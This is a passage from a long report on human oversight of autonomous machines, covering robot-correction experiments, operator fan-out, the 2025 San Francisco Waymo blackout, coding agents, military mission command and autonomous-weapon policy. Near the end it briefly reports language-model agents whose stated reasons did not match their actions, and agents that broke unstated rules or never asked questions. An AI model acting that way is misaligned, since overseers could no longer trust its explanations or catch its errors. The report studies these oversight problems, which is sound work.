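| Average time of correction, motion that revealed the goal early | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |

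Over 64 attempts, these rates amount to about five missed failures per person with the poor robot and fewer than one with the good robot. People also interrupted the good robot nearly five times when it would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the good robot and reacted to any sign of trouble, while they gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness from correcting the poor robot so often seems a less likely explanation, because people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

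This result may not conflict with the finding that people supervise reliable automation less effectively, because participants had little opportunity to become complacent. The "competent" robot still failed once in every four attempts, and participants stood beside it for a short session, expecting more pay if it succeeded. The experiment shows that people can be stricter with a better robot, but it doesn't show that they would catch a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

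Wang and colleagues propose that designers consider having a competent robot occasionally make harmless mistakes on purpose, to discourage needless corrections. This seems unwise wherever failures matter, because people missed four times as large a share of failures with the worse robot, and an uncorrected failure usually does more harm than a needless correction.

The study also tested legible motion, which lets an observer work out a robot's destination early. When two holes are side by side, an efficient path to the left one may look almost the same as a path to the right one for most of its length. A legible path to the left hole swings out to the left at the start. This should help an operator notice a wrong goal in time to correct it.

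Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether the robot needed correcting. Each combination of competence and motion had only 10 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. People also tended to intervene late. With efficient or legible motion, the robot had on average completed between 84 and 96 percent of its path when they intervened, and by then the destination is nearly obvious even from an efficient path. Legible motion may matter more in tasks where people can only correct the robot early, which was not the case here.

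The timing of a correction can provide evidence about the goal. Suppose the robot is moving toward a blue hole and will pass a red one on the way. If the person grabs it only after it passes the red hole, red is more likely to be the goal than if they had grabbed it at the start. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model on 3,585 corrections from 120 people to predict when someone with a particular goal would step in. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the timing, giving more probability to goals under which the observed timing was likely.

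Combining the timing of a correction with where the person grabbed the arm and how they first moved it gave better estimates of the goal than either source alone, but only when the researchers excluded corrections from the last tenth of the path. With those included, adding the timing made the estimates worse. The timing also didn't help once the person had finished moving the arm, because people usually let go very near the correct hole.

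The gain therefore comes at the start of a push, when it is most useful because the operator hasn't yet had to drag the arm the whole way. In the two-cup example, it would be like starting from better odds than 9 to 1. But Wang and colleagues tested the model on recorded data, and nobody has yet shown that a robot using it would respond sooner to a real operator. The 2025 results also suggest that a program that interprets the timing of corrections would have to allow for how good the operator thinks the robot is, because people corrected the competent robot about a second earlier than the poor one.

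## One operator supervising many machines

The people correcting robot arms had one arm each and could watch it the whole time. Goal commands are appealing largely because operators don't have to watch constantly. A warehouse manager who tells a robot to fetch a pallet can give a second robot its goal while the first is still driving, and then a third. Three people would be needed to drive the same three robots with joysticks. Miller argues that as armed forces put more unmanned vehicles under fewer people, they will have to delegate more and steer less.

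An operator who supervises more machines has less attention for each one. When a robot goes wrong, the operator may be busy with another, or may not have looked at the faulty one for ten minutes.

### How many machines one person can handle

Engineers estimate the limit using fan-out, the number of machines one person can run effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to bring its performance back up.

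fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to five others while it works, for a fan-out of six robots. A robot under joystick control has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one.

A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that a designer can lengthen it by making the robot slower, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the point where it gets stuck. They also imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but takes orders written in formal logic. Writing the orders could take so long that the operator would have less free time than before.

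The formula also assumes that the operator never pauses. Six robots that each need 2 minutes in every 12 would keep the operator busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the operator should supervise four robots, which would take 67 percent of their time, rather than five, which would take 83 percent.

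Cummings and Mitchell's own objection is that the formula leaves out waiting. A machine that needs help may have to wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 3 minutes of waiting, the operator in the example can handle 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3 robots instead of 6.

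They tried the revised formula on data from the MIT experiment described earlier, in which 12 people each managed four simulated aircraft. In the busier mission, including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the type of decision support. The smallest drop was in a highly automated group, whose computer fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it. The researchers reported that people whose computer suggested postponements couldn't effectively control their four aircraft. Waiting caused by lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue behind another aircraft.

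With three people in each group, these percentages are rough. The formula also treats waiting time as fixed, although it will usually grow as the operator takes on more machines. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction time grows too, because someone with more robots has more to remember about each. Cummings and Mitchell offer their result only as an upper limit, so a team that plans for the number the formula gives is probably planning for too many machines.

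### What happens between visits

Neglect time measures how long a machine keeps performing acceptably, but a machine can appear to perform well while it makes a mistake. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that is quickly approaching its target but driving into a dead end. In their experiments, users often spotted such problems and stepped in before the robot detected anything wrong, which an operator who is looking at another robot can't do.

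Suppose an operator supervises six robots and visits each in turn for 2 minutes, leaving it alone for 10 minutes between visits. A robot makes a mistake that sets off no alarm and has a correction window of 5 minutes. The operator can correct it as soon as they see it, but if it happens in the first 5 minutes after they leave, the window closes before they return. If mistakes are equally likely at any moment of the 12-minute round, 5 out of 12, or 42 percent, would become permanent. An operator with three robots would be away from each for only 4 minutes and would catch every such mistake in time.

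So an operator's fan-out can be six for keeping robots working but three for correcting their errors. The relevant number depends on how much harm an uncorrected error would do. For robots that count stock in a warehouse, six may be fine.

### Giving tasks to the group

An operator with several machines can also let them decide which machine does what. In an experiment published in 2014, operators each controlled a group of unmanned vehicles, either by assigning tasks to each vehicle or by making a list of tasks that the vehicles divided among themselves. People performed significantly better overall with the task list, and their performance held up better as the workload increased.

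This benefit extends to some kinds of correction. If one of six drones breaks down, an operator who assigned the tasks has to find new drones for its sites, while a group with a shared task list can redistribute those sites without help. Designers want software for this work because it plans routes and allocates resources faster than people can, as Cummings, How and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*.

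They also describe such planners as brittle, meaning that the planners can fail to respond to events their designers didn't foresee, and they see the operator's knowledge and experience as the remedy. A pure task list gives the operator little room to use that knowledge. For example, an operator who knows that drone 3 has a scratched camera would not give it the site that needs sharp pictures. But the task list may have nowhere to record the scratch, and if the operator takes the site away from drone 3, the planner may give it back at the next update. The 2014 study recommended a system that lets operators concentrate on the main goal but also control individual vehicles when they need to.

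### Plays, waypoints or both

The RoboFlag experiments tested that combination. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could direct the robots with waypoints, "plays," or both. A play is a preset routine that one or more robots carry out after a single command.

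In the first experiment, the opponent attacked or defended unpredictably. The delegation interface, which offered plays, raised the success rate and shortened the missions. In the second experiment, people did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or to several. People did better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight.

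Being able to switch between plays and waypoints probably mattered because each makes up for a weakness of the other. While a play fits the situation, it saves the operator from having to steer every robot by waypoints. When an opponent does something the play wasn't designed for, the operator can direct one robot by waypoints while the rest continue the play, instead of having to choose the least bad play for the whole team.

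The fan-out formula may explain why this stopped helping with eight robots. Guiding one robot by hand takes interaction time, and an operator with eight robots may have none to spare. If so, the operator can have a control for detailed correction but no time to use it. Parasuraman and colleagues' results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that choosing among many kinds of command itself takes time.

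In a later experiment with a similar game, people supervising four or eight robots were faster when they repeated the same kind of action than when they switched to a different one. Switching took longer when the robots were more automated, but it took no longer with eight robots than with four. An operator with twice as many robots will probably have to switch more often, so the total time spent switching may still rise.

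The slower switching under high automation matters more for goal commands. It fits the finding that people who have left the choices to a machine need time to work out what it is doing. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that operators in their experiment also lost time this way, but they couldn't measure it because their software recorded when operators selected an aircraft but not when they understood its situation.

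### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars there. A passenger gives a Waymo car a destination, and the software does all the driving. When a situation is unclear, the software can send a question to a remote assistant, a person who reviews the scene and gives advice.

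The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the outage, that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

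This time many requests came at once. Waymo's director of product, Chinmay Jain, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped with the early part of the blackout. As it continued into the evening, more cars met dark intersections and sent requests. Answers took longer, and cars stood still at intersections while they waited. The Voice of San Francisco reports from the hearing that Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes these as lasting two minutes or more. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stoppages per car. (Some reports give a figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they seem to confuse cars with stoppages.)

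The 7,000 crossings show that the software could usually deal with a dark signal. They are less impressive given the 1,593 stoppages, or one for every four to five crossings, although some of the stoppages may have happened away from the signals.

The people who tried to get the cars moved also had to wait. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. One passenger interviewed by Fortune (2025) tried customer support for about three minutes from a stopped car, then got out and walked. According to a summary of the hearing by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars in person. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

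Getting through to a remote assistant might not have been enough. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the assistants don't drive the cars. Some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo told Congress that staff had done this only in training. A fire department official said at the hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to.

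### Why the answers came late

In February 2026, two months after the blackout, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). That can be enough on an ordinary day. If an answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant can serve 43 cars as long as each car needs help no more than about once every 21 minutes and the requests are evenly spaced.

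The fan-out formula depends on the same condition. Cummings and Mitchell's version applies to machines that are independent of one another, meaning that a problem with one doesn't make a problem with another more likely. A blackout violates this condition because it causes the same problem for every car in the area at once.

If 60 cars each send a request at once to 5 operators, every operator has 12 requests to answer. At 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits 6 minutes.

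| Requests | Operators | Longest time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60, one each minute for an hour | 5 | 30 s |
| 60 at once | 5 | 6 min |
| 60 at once | 10 | 3 min |
| 30 at once | 5 | 3 min |
| 6 at once | 5 | 1 min |

In the first row, the operators are busy for only a tenth of the hour, so a manager looking at the average might conclude that five operators are too many.

A sustained surge is worse. If five operators can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 6 minutes. A car that requests help has in effect detected its own problem, so the first step of the correction takes no time, but the wait for an operator uses up the correction window instead.

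Stopped cars can also create more requests. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in pictures from that night were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that handles each car's request separately. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Nobody outside the company knows how much this contributed. Waymo has since told the city that it now uses a kind of triage to decide which problems to deal with first. Triage could get the car in front of an ambulance an answer in 30 seconds, though the last of the 60 cars would still wait 6 minutes.

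### Asking fewer questions

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. It updated its whole fleet so that the cars receive information about regional power outages and can cross dark intersections "more decisively."

Cutting requests by a quarter can keep the queue from growing. If 12 requests arrive each minute and the operators can answer 10, the cut reduces arrivals to 9. The change also takes effect in every car at once, while extra staff have to be on duty before the traffic lights go out. If the cars had been handling most dark signals correctly without advice, most of the confirmations were probably unnecessary.

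The risk of making cars more decisive depends on how often an assistant's answer stopped a car from doing something dangerous. Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include that number. If it were one in 200, dropping 1,000 requests would lead to five dangerous crossings with no warning to an operator. A car that stops and asks at least shows an operator that it is uncertain, so making it more decisive helps only if its judgment is good enough to act without asking.

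Information about power outages also doesn't help with other kinds of trouble. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Later events in 2026 give his concern some support. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked the state for new standards for major events and emergencies. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in more and more cities encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle.

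There are two other ways to shorten the line. One is to keep more people available than an average day needs. In a simulation of operator teams sharing a group of robots, teams with spare capacity could outperform teams working at or near their limit. Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. The law should end 53-minute holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the person who answers can move the car.

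The other way is to have fewer machines running. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems. Waymo didn't, because it wanted passengers already on their way to reach their destinations, which is a fair concern when the trains have stopped too. In November 2026 it acted earlier, reducing its fleet before a storm flooded Bay Area streets and then pausing service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down. A small team can give each car its full attention when two are in trouble instead of hundreds, so reducing the fleet early looks like the most dependable of the three measures for problems with causes nobody has foreseen.

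### Several software agents at once

A developer with five coding agents is in a similar position to the operator with six robots. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes on a task and the developer then needs 10 minutes to check the result and set the next task. The fan-out is 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3.

A faster agent lowers the fan-out, to 1.5 if it finishes the same task in 5 minutes. The developer can still approve only six tasks an hour, because each check takes 10 minutes. To get more done with faster agents, the developer has to check faster, check less, or assign bigger tasks. The experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly kept their tasks small, which makes each result easier to check but means the next one arrives sooner.

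Evidence from 2026 on how divided attention affects the result is suggestive at best. People in the first Magentic-UI study had three web jobs running at once, so they were looking elsewhere most of the times an agent went wrong. But nobody in that study ran a single job for comparison, and participants in the final study, who only had to judge finished answers, still missed many errors. So divided attention can't fully explain the missed errors, and it may not be the main cause.

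A robotaxi that stops for advice can block an ambulance, while a software agent that stops before deleting a file usually only delays its user. It is therefore reasonable for agents to ask more questions than robotaxis do, but not so many that the user starts approving requests out of habit.

Many agents instead ask too few questions. In the tests with incomplete office tasks described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash never asked its user anything. A user running ten such agents would receive no requests and see no sign that anything was wrong. If all ten worked from the same outdated instruction, they could all make the same mistake while the user was reading the first result.

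A shared cause can make correction easier, because a single message could fix all ten agents if the software can send it to all of them at once. Some RoboFlag interfaces had this ability, letting the operator send one play to several robots. A developer whose agents each run in a separate window has to find the mistake once and then correct it ten times. At 30 seconds per correction, the last agent would receive it four and a half minutes after the first.

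## How armies order by purpose and keep the power to intervene

A general has the same problem as a developer with ten coding agents, on a far larger scale. Thousands of people act on one order, the general can see almost none of them, and a correction may take hours to reach them all. Under mission command, the commander orders a purpose and subordinates choose the method. Armies that practice it have developed several ways to catch errors without taking that choice away from subordinates. They developed these methods for people who had trained together, so it is uncertain how many would work with machines.

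### Moltke's reasons

The Prussian army began to rethink how it gave orders after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. (The U.S. Army's manual on mission command, which covers this history, dates the battle to 1809.) Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, did much to turn the new ideas into a working method. Germans called it *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics," and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

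Moltke thought a general could plan how to assemble an army, but very little beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. Each big battle created a new situation, and commanders had to decide again. He also thought a commander who kept intervening spoiled his subordinates' work and took on more than one person could finish. The second problem is the fan-out problem from the previous section, since a general who spends ten minutes of every hour on each subordinate can supervise at most six.

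The manual's best example of the benefit comes from the invasion of Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their landing zones, so most of their detailed instructions no longer applied. They knew their purpose was to keep enemy forces away from the troops landing by sea. Small groups cut telephone lines, blocked roads and attacked whatever was nearby, and German reports exaggerated their number by as much as tenfold. Nobody could correct these groups during the night, so the result depended on how well they had understood the purpose before they jumped.

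### What an order states and what it leaves out

The U.S. Army bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Disciplined initiative means that subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then depart from it to achieve what the commander wanted. Risk acceptance means that commanders act on reasonable information instead of waiting for perfect information, and stand by subordinates who make honest mistakes. Commanders write down only the intent and the orders, while the other five principles describe people and what they have learned to expect of one another.

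A mission order gives the mission, the units taking part, the commander's intent, an outline of the operation, each unit's task and only the coordination the units need. Each task covers who, what, when, where and why, with the most emphasis on why. The intent should fit in a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Commanders should deliver it in person if they can, so that people can ask about anything unclear.

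A mission order leaves out how to do the task, along with anything that the unit's standard procedures cover or that everyone already understands. An order to clear a village, for instance, needn't explain how to treat prisoners, because soldiers have learned that in training. Mission orders can be short because soldiers already know most of the unstated constraints from training and shared habits. The equivalent in the grid example at the start of the report would be every robot already knowing about open drains.

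### When commanders tighten control

Under mission command, the U.S. Army tells commanders to keep adjusting how closely they control each operation, rather than always giving everyone as much freedom as possible. They are to base this on the risk, the enemy, the unit's training, how well people know and trust one another, and how uncertain the legal and ethical questions are.

Some operations need tight control because several units have to act at exactly the right moment. The manual's examples are air assaults, river crossings and combined arms breaches, in which engineers, infantry, tanks and artillery together open a way through an obstacle such as a minefield. Suppose artillery is to shell the far side of a minefield until 6:10, and engineers are to arrive there at 6:12. If the engineers find a faster route and arrive at 6:07, they walk into their own side's shells. Taking the faster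 route would otherwise have been good initiative. It is an error only because of what another unit is doing, which the engineers may not be able to see.

Commanders give subordinates more freedom in a pursuit, because units depend less on one another's timing and an opportunity can pass while someone asks permission. The degree of control can also change within one operation. An air assault needs precise timing while the helicopters fly and land, but much less once the troops are moving on the ground. This resembles mixing plays and waypoints in RoboFlag, except that the commander decides in advance which parts need detailed control.

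Subordinates keep some freedom even under tight control. The manual still expects them to depart from an order that has stopped making sense.

### Explaining the plan back

A plan is easiest to correct before anyone has moved. In what the army calls a backbrief, a subordinate works out a plan and then explains it to the commander. This shows the commander how the subordinate understood the order, whereas repeating it straight away would show only that they had heard it.

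On April 4, 1864, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, telling him to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston, then go as far into enemy country as possible and damage its resources for war. Grant declined to lay down a plan of campaign and promised to "leave you free to execute it in your own way," but he asked Sherman to send his plan of operations as early as he could.

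Sherman answered on April 10 with a specific plan. He added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. In the passage of Grant's letter that the U.S. Army reprints, Grant says only that he wants all parts of the army to work together. Sherman had worked out what this required of him, which is better evidence that he understood than repeating Grant's words would have been. The campaign didn't open until early May, so Grant had more than three weeks to correct any misunderstanding.

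A backbrief catches a misread goal and any false assumption the subordinate says aloud, but not an error that arises later. Sherman took Atlanta in September but never destroyed the army he had set out to break up, and that fall he wanted to march to the sea instead of chasing it. He proposed this to Grant by telegraph and set off in November after Grant agreed. Both men had to keep explaining themselves after April as the war changed.

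Two sensible plans can also conflict. If one company plans to blow up a bridge at half past three and another plans to cross it at four, a commander who hears the two plans on different days may miss the problem. In a rehearsal, the leaders of all the units walk through the operation together, often on a large model of the ground, and each says what their unit will do at each stage. The two captains would probably discover the conflict when they got to the bridge in the rehearsal. Rehearsals take time, though, and leaders can only practice for events someone has thought of.

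### Keeping hold of an operation once it starts

After the operation begins, a commander can use several other devices.

A phase line is a line on the map, often along a road or river, that units report reaching or may not cross without permission. It works like a waypoint but leaves most of the route open. If a battalion advances at 2 kilometers an hour and the lines are 4 kilometers apart, headquarters will normally hear from it every two hours and can suspect a problem if it doesn't. Trackers now show many units' positions continuously, but not where those units should be. The U.S. Army also values lines and checkpoints when a plan breaks down, because they give people shared reference points for agreeing on a new one.

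Commanders reserve some decisions for themselves. A brigade commander may let a battalion defend a river in any way it likes but keep the decision to destroy the bridge. The commander can't correct that decision after the charges go off, so any useful check has to come before. This works as long as the battalion recognizes when it has reached a reserved decision. It may fail to recognize one if the order reserves "destroying the bridge" and the battalion only means to block it with a burning truck.

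Commanders can also ask in advance for particular reports, usually on facts that would change their next decision. For example, they might ask to be told at once if enemy tanks come south of the river. These requests help commanders notice a false assumption or an outdated goal sooner, because someone on the spot is already looking. But like a list of constraints, they cover only what the commander thought of in advance.

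Under command by negation, subordinates announce what they are about to do and then do it unless the commander objects. The U.S. Navy uses it around aircraft carriers, where an attack may leave no time to ask permission, and officers introduce these announcements with "unless otherwise directed." Similarly, under the army's manual, subordinates should, as far as possible, report what they intend to do and go ahead unless the commander refuses.

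The weakness of command by negation is that silence can mean either approval or an unread message. Suppose a captain reports at 2:00 that the ship will leave its position at 2:10 to follow a possible submarine. If the admiral's staff read the message at 2:04, take three minutes to decide against the move and need one minute to reply, the captain hears at 2:08 and stays. If they don't read it until 2:07, the answer arrives at 2:11, after the ship has gone. In both cases the captain hears nothing before 2:08 and can't tell what the silence means. The operators in the MIT experiment had the same difficulty in the admiral's role, with 30 seconds to notice and veto a strike.

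All of these devices depend on subordinates to report accurately, so some commanders have also sent their own observers. The military historian Martin van Creveld called this a "directed telescope." Napoleon, the usual example, sent trusted officers to inspect a particular road or unit and report straight to him, while ordinary reports came up through the ranks. An observer can catch an error that the subordinate hasn't noticed or would rather not mention. But one observer sees only one place, and subordinates may feel spied on, which damages the trust that the rest of the system depends on.

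| Device | Error it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Backbrief | Misread goal; false assumption in the plan | Anything that goes wrong later |
| Rehearsal | Conflicts of time or place between units | Events nobody thought to rehearse |
| Phase line | A unit in the wrong place, or too early or late | What the unit does between lines |
| Reserved decision | An irreversible step the commander doesn't want | A step the subordinate doesn't recognize as reserved |
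| Report requested in advance | False assumption; goal overtaken by events | Facts the commander didn't ask about |
| Command by negation | A bad decision the commander can recognize | A message the commander reads too late |
| Directed telescope | Errors the subordinate hasn't seen or reported | Errors where the observer isn't looking |

### Spicheren, August 6, 1870

In the third week of the Franco-Prussian War, Moltke hoped to trap a large part of the French army near the Saar, the river along the border. The Prussian Second Army would attack from the front while the First Army struck the French left flank and the Third Army came up from the southeast. The armies needed to arrive together, and Moltke didn't expect them to be ready before about August 9. Until then the First Army had to wait, which its commander, Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, disliked. He was 73 and known for being bold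 and stubborn.

Moltke was with the king in Mainz, about 125 kilometers from the Saar, and knew that the two armies were getting in each other's way. On August 5 headquarters ordered Steinmetz to leave one of the Second Army's roads free, but left him to choose where to go. The next day his troops moved forward to the river. This took them off the road, but it brought his leading division to Saarbrücken, in front of the Second Army.

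That morning Prussian patrols found that the French had left the hills directly above Saarbrücken. General Kameke, who commanded the leading division, concluded that they were retreating. He asked his corps commander whether he could occupy the hills, and the commander left the decision to him. At around noon Kameke attacked the next heights, near the village of Spicheren, where he thought he faced a rear guard but in fact faced a whole French corps of nearly 30,000 men.

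Kameke's division could neither win nor safely withdraw. Prussian commanders from both armies heard the guns and marched toward them without waiting for orders, as their training encouraged. Steinmetz reached the field only in the evening. The French withdrew at nightfall, after another German division had threatened the road behind them. The Germans lost nearly 4,900 men and the French about 4,100.

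Nobody had planned the battle, so Moltke could learn of it only after it had begun. However early the first telegram reached him in Mainz, an order to stop would have had to go by wire to the First Army and then by rider to Kameke, whose men were already pinned below the heights. By then reinforcing them was probably safer than calling them back. Moltke could still change the next week's movements. The French were falling back toward Metz, so he gave up the trap on the Saar and made new plans for all three armies.

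The initiative that rescued Kameke had also got him into trouble. Under today's U.S. Army manual, subordinates should consider before acting on their own whether the action serves the higher commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of upsetting the timing of the whole operation. Kameke could judge the ground in front of him, although he misjudged it, but he could not judge how an early battle would affect a plan for three armies. He did ask, but his question went only one level up, to a general who answered in the spirit of *Auftragstaktik*.

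An earlier check might have worked. If Moltke had told both armies to report before any division crossed the Saar, a telegram could have reached him that morning, while Kameke's men could still have halted at the river. An observer from Mainz riding with the First Army might also have helped. A backbrief from Steinmetz would have helped only if he had known on August 5 that he was about to start a battle, and there is little reason to think he did.

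In his history of the war, Moltke admitted that nobody had foreseen the battle of Spicheren, but thought that a victory in the field almost always fits a larger plan. That is a fair defense, and it also shows how an acceptable result can hide a bad method. Steinmetz kept his command. Twelve days after Spicheren, at Gravelotte, he sent his troops across a ravine in attacks that caused heavy casualties, and in September the king made him a governor far from the front.

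### Giving intent to a machine

The case for ordering machines by purpose begins with Moltke's reasons. Jamming can cut a drone's radio link, and a drone that has only waypoints will keep following them even if they no longer make sense. A drone given the purpose could choose another way to achieve it, as the paratroopers did. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* describes AI systems as already able to analyze and rank threats and carry out parts of a mission on their own, and predicts that this will transform the pace of fighting. At that pace, an officer who had to approve each step would soon be the slowest part of the system.

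Machines have some advantages as subordinates. Copies of one program have identical training, unlike lieutenants. Machines can rehearse a mission overnight in simulation many more times than a battalion could. They also don't resent observers or disobey out of pride.

But a short mission order works because soldiers have already learned in training the constraints it leaves out. A machine that hasn't learned them gets only the order. In the tests described earlier, software agents almost always broke the rules that researchers had left out, and many asked few questions or none, whereas an army expects a lieutenant to speak up when an order is unclear. Weapons probably have the same problem of missing constraints, though the failure rates from those tests don't apply to them.

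Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that a person, not a machine, must make the decision to kill. In August 2009 he led a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented this. But a child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and in his view a program that matches patterns can't judge which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to misidentify.

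Ramos's story supports only part of his argument. He had experience, trusted soldiers and several sources that agreed, and human judgment still failed. An opponent could reasonably ask how often a machine would have failed with the same information, which can't be determined from one incident. The story is better evidence of what people contribute after an error. A panicked radio call alerted Ramos, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The U.S. Army lets commanders delegate authority but never responsibility, so an officer who gives a machine the same freedom as a platoon leader is responsible for what it does, with no subordinate to share the blame or explain what happened.

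Trust is also harder to build with a machine. Soldiers earn it over time through shared training and operations, and even the army finds this difficult. According to the manual, practice in garrison, where units spend their time between operations, is essential preparation for using mission command under fire. But War Room (2025), the Army War College's online journal, reports that the army has struggled to use mission command there. In 52 student papers on the subject, one recurring obstacle was excessive bureaucracy. With a machine, even a long record may no longer predict behavior after a software update. U.S. policy accounts for this by requiring senior officials to review an autonomous weapon again if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside what they approved.

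Backbriefs may not transfer well to software either. Sherman's letter was useful to Grant because Grant knew Sherman, and Sherman would carry out the plan himself. A language model can explain a plan fluently and then act differently, and the shopping agents described earlier sometimes gave reasons that didn't match what they did. Software can still show its plan to a person for approval, but a good explanation doesn't prove understanding.

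An army can still give machines a purpose, but it should probably give them more written limits than a human subordinate would need. The Institute for National Strategic Studies asks anyone who calls a system autonomous to specify which of its functions are autonomous, how far that autonomy extends, and how the limits will work in practice. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, argues that the military should treat the whole software-driven "kill chain," the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would make the limits harder to write, because one program may find the target and another choose the weapon, and each could misinterpret the commander's intent.

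### When a weapon can't finish as intended

The main U.S. policy on such limits is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires developers and commanders to have enough evidence from testing, training and procedures to be confident that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, area and other relevant constraints consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

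Suppose a commander gives a weapon 20 minutes to find and destroy a radar truck inside a square 5 kilometers on each side. If the weapon hasn't found the truck after 20 minutes, or if the truck leaves the square before then, the weapon has to stop or request instructions. If someone has jammed the radio link, it can't send a request, so it has to stop. Some software agents also have automatic limits like these.

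The rule covers a weapon that searches too long or strays too far, but not one that mistakes a bakery van for the radar truck after six minutes in the middle of the square. The other constraints could cover that error, but only if someone has put them in a form the weapon can check. The Department of Defense relies more on testing and the operator for such errors. Its directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each target.

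The area limit is fairly new. The 2012 text had only a time limit, according to Paul Scharre, who compared the two versions for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. He adds that testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to "provide sufficient confidence," which is a softer requirement.

Under the directive, a weapon that reaches its limits must stop or request input from its operator. The U.S. Army, by contrast, wants subordinates who are unsure whether to contact the commander or seize a brief opportunity to act, provided they can stay within the intent. The Army's 1941 regulations warned that inaction would be criticized more severely than an error of judgment. The stricter rule for weapons seems right while machines interpret intent less reliably than soldiers do, but an enemy who learns the limits can drive the truck out of the square and wait.

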